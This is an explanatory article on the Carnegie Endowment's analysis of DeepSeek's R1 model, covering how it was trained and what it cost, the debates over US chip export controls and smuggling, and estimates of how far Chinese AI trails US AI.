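# The Carnegie Endowment's analysis of DeepSeek and Chinese open-weight AI models

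## What DeepSeek released, and who at Carnegie wrote about it

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, founded in 2023 by the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which is a language model that works through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Anyone could download R1 for free, and it performed about as well as o1, a reasoning model that the US company OpenAI had introduced only months earlier. A week later US technology stocks fell sharply, and President Trump commented publicly on the release.

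R1 is an open-weight model. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, alter it and build products on it. Many commentators called R1 "open source", a term that usually implies that the training code and data are available as well. DeepSeek described its methods at length but did not release its training data, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the software behind DeepSeek's previous model was not public either.

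### The Carnegie texts

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a research institute in Washington. Matt Sheehan, who studies China's AI industry, and Scott Singer, who works on the governance of the most advanced models, now co-direct the Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative*. Sam Winter-Levy and Alasdair Phillips-Robins wrote about chips and national security, and Sylvester Quansah was an analyst in the Africa programme. Their main texts on DeepSeek and its consequences in 2025 were these:

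- 28 January: Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, answered questions about the market turmoil, chip controls and Chinese policy.
- 28 January: Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared Chinese and Western safety commitments.
- 28 January: Sheehan explained the release on the radio, in NPR Illinois' *Is the Chinese company DeepSeek an existential threat to America's AI industry?*
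- 25 March: Quansah (2025), in *DeepSeek R1*, considered what cheap and downloadable models could do for Africa.
- 17 July: Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, set out a theory of how Beijing alternates between promoting AI and controlling it.
- 12 December: Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, assessed Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell a stronger chip there.

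Carnegie prints a notice under its commentaries that it "does not take institutional positions on public policy issues", so the views on DeepSeek belong to these five people, not to Carnegie.

### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, a general-purpose language model released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives V3's size as 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). This is because V3 uses a "mixture of experts" design. Many of its layers contain a large set of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores how well each expert suits the token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) reports that V3's router picks 8 experts out of 256, while a shared expert processes every token. The layer then adds up the outputs of the chosen experts, weighted by their scores. Since the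 other experts stay idle, each token takes far less computation than it would in a conventional network of the same size.

Such a router tends to overload a few experts, which wastes the rest and slows the hardware. To correct this, DeepSeek added a small bias to each expert's score, lowering the bias when the expert had received too many tokens and raising it when the expert had received too few. The company also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory, and arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them. No single measure was spectacular, but together they explain much of how DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with a fairly small cluster.

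V3's base version had learned to predict text. To turn it into a reasoning model, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a first experiment, R1-Zero, that used no human examples of reasoning. The model generated 16 answers to each problem in mathematics, coding or logic. Simple rules then checked whether the final result was correct, for mathematics, or whether the program passed a set of tests, for code. Answers earned a further reward for keeping the reasoning and the result in their proper places.

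What counted was how an answer compared with the other 15. If r is the reward for one answer, its "advantage" is

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then shifts the model towards the correct answers and away from the wrong ones, with limits on how much any single step can change it. A problem the model always solves, or never solves, gives no signal. The older standard method needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. Comparing answers within a group makes that network unnecessary, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

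Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer and began to include checks and fresh starts that nobody had written into the training data. They were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

R1 was the repaired version of R1-Zero. DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning, now with a reward for keeping to one language. It then collected about 600,000 correct pieces of reasoning from the resulting model and added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. It trained the base model on the whole set and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. These steps improved performance mostly outside mathematics.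 R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely above R1-Zero, but on ArenaHard, where another model judges answers to open-ended requests, it scored 92.3 to R1-Zero's 53.6.

The December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2% on the same AIME test. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, R1 was rated 2,029 and o1 2,061. R1 was weaker than o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%), and much weaker on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek tested its own model but copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so the two sets of scores do not come from one controlled comparison. Rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, gave some outside support for rough parity. On 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model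 in the site's ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

In January, soon after R1's release, media reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek's researchers later told the referees of a journal article that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's web training data contained text written by those models. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face and one of the referees, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's outputs, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work showed that the training method was probably good enough without them.

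### What the $5.6 million covers

The best-known figure about DeepSeek, $5.576 million, is an estimate of the cost of renting the chips to train V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* counts 2.788 million hours of use across all the chips and assumes a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. At $3, the estimate would be $8.4 million. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first US limits on sales to China. The cluster had 2,048 of them, so each ran for about 1,361 hours, or 57 days.

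DeepSeek gave no such estimate for R1 until September 2025, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* in *Nature*. In the supplementary material, they estimated R1's additional cost at $294,000, for work on 512 H800s.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
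| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 in total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 in total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The two totals add up to about $5.9 million, but neither covers the full cost of developing the ability to train these models. DeepSeek excluded earlier research and trial runs from the V3 figure. Winter-Levy pointed out in January that it also left out the cost of building data centres, buying the chips and employing a large technical team. A less obvious omission is the training of an early R1-series model whose output was used in V3's final tuning. The 5,000 hours budgeted for that stage leave little room for it. The R1 figure leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model,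 which DeepSeek ran on a different type of chip.

Even so, DeepSeek's efficiency was real. Winter-Levy compared the roughly 2,000 chips used for V3 with the more than 16,000 that Meta had used for its latest system, and concluded that DeepSeek had trained a highly capable model more efficiently than its US competitors. Comparing two training runs is fairer than the popular comparison of $5.6 million with the budgets of whole companies.

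### What a laptop can run

Sheehan observed in the January interview that anyone with a laptop and an internet connection could download R1. But an ordinary laptop, with a few dozen gigabytes of memory at best, can't run it at a useful speed. The model's 671 billion parameters fill 671 gigabytes at 8 bits (one byte) each, and most of that has to be in fast memory. For the experiments in *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025), researchers ran V3, which is the same size as R1, on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips of 141 gigabytes each.

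People who run "R1" on a laptop are using one of six much smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside the full one. These have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by training existing open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on the 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1. The "DeepSeek-R1-8B" in *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification*, for instance, is a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. With its parameters compressed to 4 bits each, it takes up about 4 gigabytes, which a laptop can handle. The 70-billion-parameter version needs 35 gigabytes at the same compression, so it is practical only on expensive machines.

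Most users therefore used the full R1 on someone else's server, often through DeepSeek's own app. This affects safety because DeepSeek's service used a filter that sent suspicious conversations to V3 for review. In the company's test of 1,120 risky questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time without the filter and 8.5% with it, compared with 9.0% for o1. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filter, and DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged in *DeepSeek-R1* that further training by outsiders could also weaken the safeguards inside the model. By September 2025 users had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, more than any other open-weight model there.

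### The reaction in January 2025

The stock market reacted a week later. On 27 January Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its value, or about $600 billion, which Timcke, in *The value of plurality*, describes as the largest single loss for any firm in history. Investors had assumed that the best models would need ever more chips. Sheehan explained that if demand for AI stayed constant, DeepSeek's lower need for computing power would reduce chip companies' revenue, but that cheaper models could also raise total demand and leave those companies better off. Winter-Levy saw a wider worry about overbuilding, because OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle had announced Stargate, a venture to spend at least $100 billion on computing infrastructure, only the week before.

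Trump said that the release "should be a wake-up call for our industries". Some of his advisers called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch shocked the United States into a space race. Policymakers and business commentators widely adopted the phrase, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. In *Winning the Defining Contest*, Williams (2025) wrote that narratives of US leadership in AI had "collapsed" that month. The release was a shock partly because OpenAI had told senior officials, including members of the National Security Council, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, as Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI later recalled (The Washington Times, 2025).

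Sheehan told NPR that DeepSeek had surprised people by matching OpenAI "so quickly, so cheaply and so openly". Openness mattered commercially because companies such as OpenAI and Google hoped to sell access to their models, and people could now download a rival of similar quality for free. He also expected officials to worry about Americans' data reaching China through the DeepSeek app, much as they had about TikTok.

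Quansah saw the same events as good news for poorer countries. If a Chinese laboratory with limited funds could compete with the best in the world, he argued, African countries could do so too, given strategic investment. This argument relies heavily on the $5.6 million that Quansah gives as the development cost of R1. It is weaker if that figure covers only what renting chips for V3's final training run would cost, at a company that already had the chips and the staff. He also argued that African developers could adapt a downloaded model to Swahili, Hausa or Amharic. That doesn't depend on the cost of training, but DeepSeek had optimised R1 for Chinese and English and warned that it might slip into English when handling other languages. Quansah cautioned that Africa would still need computing power, data centres and research laboratories.

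The debate in Washington quickly turned to chips. Winter-Levy expected US companies to use DeepSeek's success to press for looser export controls, or at least for an end to the Diffusion Framework, the rule on worldwide chip sales that the Biden administration had issued that month.

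## Did DeepSeek show that US chip export controls had failed?

R1 was good evidence that the first version of the controls had failed, but much weaker evidence against their replacement, because DeepSeek reported training its models on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

### The chips that the first rule missed

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. A chip under either limit remained legal. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design such a chip, and that Chinese customers would have to use the V100, from 2017, in the meantime.

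US officials had overlooked a feature of Nvidia's chips, as Gregory Allen explains in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Each chip contains tiny fuses that let Nvidia switch off defective parts after manufacture. Nvidia blew fuses on its A100 to slow its connections to other chips, left the processing power alone, and sold the result as the A800. The H800, a similar version of the H100, needed only minor re-engineering. Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, but the government didn't ban the two chips until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in those twelve months exceeded $9 billion, although that includes some products with little use in AI.

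| Nvidia chip | US rule on sales to China |
|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Illegal since October 2022 |
| A800, H800 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | Legal until April 2025; licences on offer again from July 2025 |
| H200 | Illegal until December 2025; since then legal with a licence |

Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle while they could legally buy chips almost as good as the banned ones. Industry sources told CSIS that by early 2024 large operations were smuggling H100s into China, and The Information later interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks. That timing suggests the tighter October 2023 rule had begun to deprive Chinese companies of chips they wanted.

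DeepSeek may also have owned smuggled chips. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, reported that the company had 10,000 H100s. Allen considered it credible that DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, because many of its engineering measures suit chips with a slow interconnect, but the company could have owned other chips too. If SemiAnalysis is right, poor enforcement contributed to DeepSeek's success, along with a badly drafted rule.

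### The argument that the controls backfired

John Villasenor argued against the controls in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (29 January 2025), saying that they might be speeding up Chinese AI. Engineers with almost unlimited computing power are under little pressure to use it sparingly. DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not get huge numbers of the best chips, so they looked for more efficient ways to train, and Villasenor expected other Chinese laboratories to be doing the same. The controls were also already weakened by a busy black market and by the ease with which Chinese companies could use chips in other countries over the internet.

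His most serious argument was that China would eventually make its own advanced chips, and would then have plenty of computing power as well as the methods it developed when it had little. He wanted the United States to stay ahead through investment and regulation that encourages innovation, and to stop trying to hinder its rivals.

How much this should worry Washington depends on who benefits from the new methods. Suppose the controls halve a Chinese laboratory's supply of chips, and scarcity leads it to double what it gets out of each one, so its total output stays the same. If it then publishes the method, a US competitor can double its own output without having lost any chips. DeepSeek published nearly all of its methods, and US companies were already adopting them by the time Allen wrote. The argument is stronger if scarcity also speeds up Chinese chipmaking, since the United States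 can't offset that by copying published methods.

### The argument for tighter controls

Several analysts drew the opposite lesson. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), doubted that a scarcity of chips explained much of DeepSeek's efficiency. Over the previous twelve years, they wrote, better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, which compounds to a reduction of about 262,000-fold. US companies with plenty of chips were also building small, cheap models. If scarcity produced better research, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. This is a good reply to the claim that the controls sped up China's progress overall, but it leaves open whether the controls prompted particular inventions, such as ways of working around slow connections between chips.

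Allen thought it entirely possible that China would already have been ahead of the US without any controls, because before 2022 its leading companies were spending nearly as much on data centres as US companies and its researchers were publishing nearly as many highly cited papers. Nvidia was also selling every chip it could get made, so more chips for China would have meant fewer for other customers, most of them American.

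DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the most direct testimony. He said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He has also said that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. Liang has an interest in looser rules because his company buys chips, but DeepSeek's conduct fits what he said. When users rushed to its app in early 2025, it suffered outages and stopped accepting new accounts. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a shortage of computing capacity was a much more likely cause.

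These analysts wanted the government to close the remaining gaps, starting with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the October 2023 limits. By RAND's figures, the H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance. But it had fast memory, which matters greatly when a reasoning model works through long chains of steps, so it could be very useful for running R1 even though it was poor for training. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) also proposed controlling remote access to chips abroad, which would have required a bill that had passed the House but stalled in the Senate. These proposals depend on the government being able to enforce more complicated rules, and Lin and Heim themselves called the responsible agency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, chronically underfunded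 and understaffed.

### Winter-Levy's two theories

In his January conversation with Sheehan, Winter-Levy also argued that the controls still mattered. He said that DeepSeek had bought most of its chips when selling them to China was legal, and that the controls had had a real effect only since October 2023. Nvidia's newest generation, which China could not buy, was only just reaching US data centres, so a gap could reopen as US companies put it to use.

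He then argued that more computing power lets a company run more experiments, generate more training data and serve its best models to more people. DeepSeek had achieved a lot with little computing power, and would almost certainly achieve more if it had additional chips.

He distinguished two theories of what export controls can do. The "most optimistic" one was that they could prevent China from training any highly capable frontier system, and R1 cast doubt on it. The "more realistic" one was that they could slow China's efforts to build a robust AI industry and spread powerful systems through its economy and armed forces. He argued that R1 did not refute the second theory, because building one impressive model takes far less computing power than serving billions of people.

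If DeepSeek bought its chips before the controls took effect, R1 did not really test the optimistic theory either, because a supporter could reply that a properly drafted rule in 2022 would have prevented R1. The small size of the cluster is stronger evidence against the theory. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips, and a determined company can stockpile or smuggle that many under almost any rule.

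In the conversation, Sheehan said that DeepSeek's efficiency was "likely a knock-on effect" of the controls, which had forced Chinese companies to be creative. That could be true even if the controls had no real effect until October 2023. DeepSeek released V3 more than a year after the rule was tightened that month, by which time it could no longer legally buy more H800s. Even the 2022 rule had a small effect, since it was the reason for the H800's slow interconnect, around which DeepSeek designed much of its software. The controls could thus have shaped how the company worked without denying it the means to train a good model. Sheehan was still right to say "likely", because DeepSeek's parent company had been obsessed with efficient computing before there were any controls, and nobody can say how much of the saving would have happened without them.

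The realistic theory has a different weakness in that it is hard to disprove. If Chinese companies fall behind, a supporter can say the controls are working, and if they keep up, that they would have been further ahead without the controls. Winter-Levy also said that everything depended on Washington continuing to close loopholes, so a supporter can blame any failure on smuggling. But some of the theory's consequences can be checked. If a chip shortage is holding Chinese companies back, they should want US chips whenever these are on offer, and some should break the law to get them when they are not. It would count against the theory if those companies turned down Nvidia's chips because Huawei's were just as good, or if they served customers around the world on Chinese chips alone.

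### From the H20 ban to the H200

For a few months, US policy moved the way advocates of tighter controls wanted. In April 2025 the Commerce Department stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, and the company took a $5.5 billion write-off. In July the department promised licences after all, and in August Trump defended the reversal by calling the chip "obsolete". By then Beijing had its own objections. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) recounts that Chinese authorities cited security concerns and told companies not to buy the H20, and that Nvidia stopped making it.

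Meanwhile, DeepSeek was struggling to do without Nvidia's chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had delayed R2, the planned successor to R1, after persistent technical problems training it on Huawei's Ascend chips, and had returned to Nvidia's chips for training. In December, DeepSeek's researchers again described computing power as a constraint in their paper on V3.2. Both reports support the realistic theory. By mid-2026, however, DeepSeek had optimised V4, a model close to the frontier, to run on Ascend chips, so its dependence on Nvidia was shrinking, at least for inference.

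On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Winter-Levy had said in January that he did not think the administration would respond to a Chinese breakthrough "by allowing the Chinese to buy more advanced American chips", though he hedged that it was "anyone's guess" whether security hawks or exporters would have more influence. His prediction held for the first months but was wrong by the end of the year. McGuire writes in *China’s AI Chip Deficit* that the H200 decision was driven partly by a fear that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia. So even if it was not a response to DeepSeek, Washington was still responding to perceived Chinese progress by allowing the sale of better chips. The administration had also formally scrapped the Diffusion Framework in May 2025.

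### How many chips, or which chips?

The decision appalled the hawks. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it "a transformational moment for U.S. technology policy". Rush Doshi, who had worked on China at the National Security Council, thought it "possibly decisive in the AI race", and the former national security adviser Jake Sullivan said it was "nuts". In response, four days after the announcement, Phillips-Robins agreed that the decision was strategically baffling, that it would alienate allies whom Washington had pressed to restrict their own sales, and that Trump seemed to have got nothing for it. But he argued that the number of chips China could amass mattered far more than which chips it could buy.

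The H200 was about 30% more powerful than the best Chinese chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C, and Huawei did not expect to match it until late 2027. The gap in production was larger. Public estimates suggested that US companies would make at least 20 times as many chips as Chinese companies in 2025, adjusted for performance, and at least 50 times as many in 2026. Phillips-Robins cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China would probably buy more than 2 million chips in a year without a limit. That would cut the US advantage in installed computing power from more than 10 times to between 1.2 and 5 times. A couple of hundred thousand chips would help the companies that bought them but leave the US with a large advantage, and many would replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or rented abroad.

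He expected the smaller number. Trump had kept the licence requirement, so officials could cap each sale, revoke approvals or let them expire, and hold shipments back as leverage. There was a precedent in the Gulf. Trump had promised deals there involving millions of chips in May 2025, but six months later the Commerce Department had approved 35,000.

McGuire and Phillips-Robins disagree less than their tone suggests. McGuire warned that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. Phillips-Robins also thought that millions of chips would risk upending the race. But the type of chip matters more than Phillips-Robins allowed. By McGuire's figures, an H200 has over six times the processing power of an H20, so 200,000 H200s would be worth more than 1.2 million H20s for training. The 30% lead over Huawei may also be too low. DeepSeek's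 researchers found that Huawei's 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100, which has slower memory than the H200.

### What China bought in 2026

The US government approved far more than a trickle of chip sales to China. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) describes records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Officials also did not use delay as leverage in the way Phillips-Robins had hoped. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales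 faster.

Few of these chips arrived, mainly because the Chinese government refused them. By mid-May Chinese companies had not bought a single H200. Trump said that this was "because they chose not to", but the government had made the choice. The Brookings commentary suggests that Chinese officials wanted guaranteed demand for domestic chips, even if that meant weaker AI models for a while, and believed that Chinese companies could increasingly manage with those chips. It also suggests that they feared a repeat of the H20 ban, which Washington had imposed after Chinese companies came to depend on that chip. McGuire had dismissed China's refusal of the H20 as almost certainly a bargaining tactic to obtain something better. That became harder to believe after Beijing refused the better H200 too.

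In July Beijing relented slightly, telling Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, if they stated how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. The United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the hardware outside the mainland, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which cites a Financial Times report.

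Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. The sales were around 2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. The company did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

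Phillips-Robins was therefore right that few chips would be delivered despite the big announcement, but mostly for the wrong reason. He had noticed early signs of resistance in Beijing, yet he expected many Chinese companies to get approval and relied mainly on Washington to limit sales. Washington approved several times the couple of hundred thousand chips he considered tolerable. If Beijing had let its companies buy freely, the outcome might have been much closer to what the hawks feared.

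The episode mostly supports Winter-Levy's realistic theory. Requests for 3.4 million chips suggest a real shortage, even if some applicants asked for more than they expected to get. The Brookings commentary is very critical of the controls, but it also accepts that they are why Chinese models trail US ones by months. It makes the same objection that Villasenor raised in 2025, that the controls are helping to create a Chinese chip industry that will no longer need Nvidia. But even on generous assumptions about Huawei's output, McGuire expected its total computing power to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Phillips-Robins also noted that China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the chip controls, so they can't be its only cause.

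### Smuggling and the Senate hearing

Licensed sales account for only some of the chips that reach Chinese developers. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

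Huang maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. His denial covered Megaspeed, a Singapore company that senators questioned him about. He described new software for detecting smuggling but added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of repeatedly lying to justify his sales to China.

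The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also raised reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced US chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Villasenor had listed both the black market and remote access as weaknesses of the controls almost two years earlier. Huang's admission confirms that the black market persists and that some Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips enough to break the law, but it doesn't show the scale of the trade. Without that number, it is impossible to say how much the controls have slowed China.

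## How far behind the United States is Chinese AI, and in which race?

Several groups have measured the gap between Chinese and American AI with the chip controls in place, though nobody knows how close the two would be without them. In late 2026, the best Chinese models trailed the best US ones by about three months on general tests and roughly six months in cybersecurity. Chinese models led among those that anyone can download. The Carnegie scholars had much less evidence in January 2025, most of it from a single model.

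### From o1 to R1, in days

In his January conversation with Winter-Levy, Sheehan said that R1 was roughly on par with "OpenAI's o1 model from last September", and that DeepSeek had finished an initial version a couple of months after OpenAI's release. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, in September and the full o1 in December. DeepSeek also had an early version, R1-Lite-Preview, which people could try on its website in November but not download.

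| US model | Chinese model | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (12 September 2024) | R1-Lite-Preview (20 November 2024) | 69 |
| o1-preview (12 September 2024) | R1 (20 January 2025) | 130 |
| Full o1 (5 December 2024) | R1 (20 January 2025) | 46 |

Sheehan's "couple months" fits the 69 days between the two previews. For competition mathematics, 46 days is also defensible, because R1 matched the December version of o1 there. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a broader measure and gives the longest gap, 130 days. It counts back from the day R1's weights became public to the release of o1-preview, the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for models of different dates. That is a little over four months, so OpenAI's claim to US officials of a four-to-six-month lead was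 less wrong than the shock in Washington suggested.

Sheehan named OpenAI's next model, o3, as the test to watch. Early reports said that it dramatically outperformed o1, and he wondered whether a lack of computing power or of new ideas would stop DeepSeek from matching it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. On 28 May, 42 days after the release and 159 days after the announcement, DeepSeek published an update of R1. In DeepSeek's own tests, the update scored 87.5% on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, close to the 88.9% that OpenAI had reported for o3.

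DeepSeek was slower after that. The planned R2 ran into trouble on Huawei's chips, and V3.2, which DeepSeek described as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5, arrived in December 2025, nearly four months after GPT-5. V4 Pro did better in 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models, puts it 2.2 months behind the first closed model with the same score, the smallest gap it has recorded. Other companies also reproduced what DeepSeek had done, as Sheehan had expected. By late 2026 two of them, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, made the Chinese models that analysts most often compared with the US frontier.

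### Sheehan's two races

Measuring the gap in days only makes sense if both sides are in the same race, which Sheehan doubted. One race is to build the most powerful model, perhaps even artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The other is to build useful, cheap models that people and companies around the world adopt. He thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were focused on AGI, while Chinese companies tended to focus on models that could make money now. DeepSeek was hard to place, because its founder was committed to AGI but its cheap model drew attention to the contest for users. Sheehan called it an open technical and political question which race would matter more.

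Calling R1 a "Sputnik moment" leaves little room for that question. It implies that a rival government's programme had caught up, and the natural response is to spend more and regulate less, as Winter-Levy expected the Trump administration to do. The comparison fits poorly in one respect, because Sputnik put the Soviet Union ahead, while R1 only brought a Chinese company close to level, and any American could download it the same day.

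Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, went further than Sheehan in the other direction. In a Hoover Institution podcast (2025), she said that "the race is to adopt, not invent". She argued that DeepSeek had recreated the performance of OpenAI's best model for less money and released the result for free, while US companies were so focused on beating each other that they might lose to Chinese companies. She had leaned towards pausing and protecting the technology, but after R1 she thought this was misguided, because much of the ability to build these models is in people's heads. More than half of the DeepSeek researchers whose careers her team could trace had never trained outside China.

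Zegart's argument is persuasive about where R1 had its effect, but it undervalues invention. She said R1 was not a major engineering milestone, whereas Gregory Allen of CSIS examined the methods and judged some of them "genuinely new" (Lim, 2025, *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S*). Being first also still matters if the most powerful models can do things that slightly weaker ones can't.

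In March 2025, Allen wrote that it was unrealistic to expect a US lead of more than a year or two in the most powerful models, even with extremely aggressive export controls. Eight months later Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, said on a Carnegie podcast that the gap was probably six months, though not long before he would have put it at one or two years (Chivvis and Kahl 2025, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*). Kahl described five races: to reach the frontier of capability, to use AI across the economy, to supply other countries, to adopt it in government and the armed forces, and a race to the bottom that both sides should avoid. He thought China was much closer, or ahead, in almost all of them except the first.

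### Why estimates of the gap differ

Most measurements since then compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the results are a fair guide to the gap between the two countries. But a Chinese company may keep its best model closed, and US companies have unreleased models.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates by that research group, including its work on how well models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. For cybersecurity there are two main sources: Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, and the British government's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

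| Source | Date | Ability tested | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General, best model | 93 days |

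Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different dates. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December 2026, matches the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached on Raschka's scale on 1 September. Moonshot began selling access 52 days after that, on 23 October, and published the weights after 64 days, on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The measured lag is therefore shortest on the day a model is released and grows until a better one replaces it.

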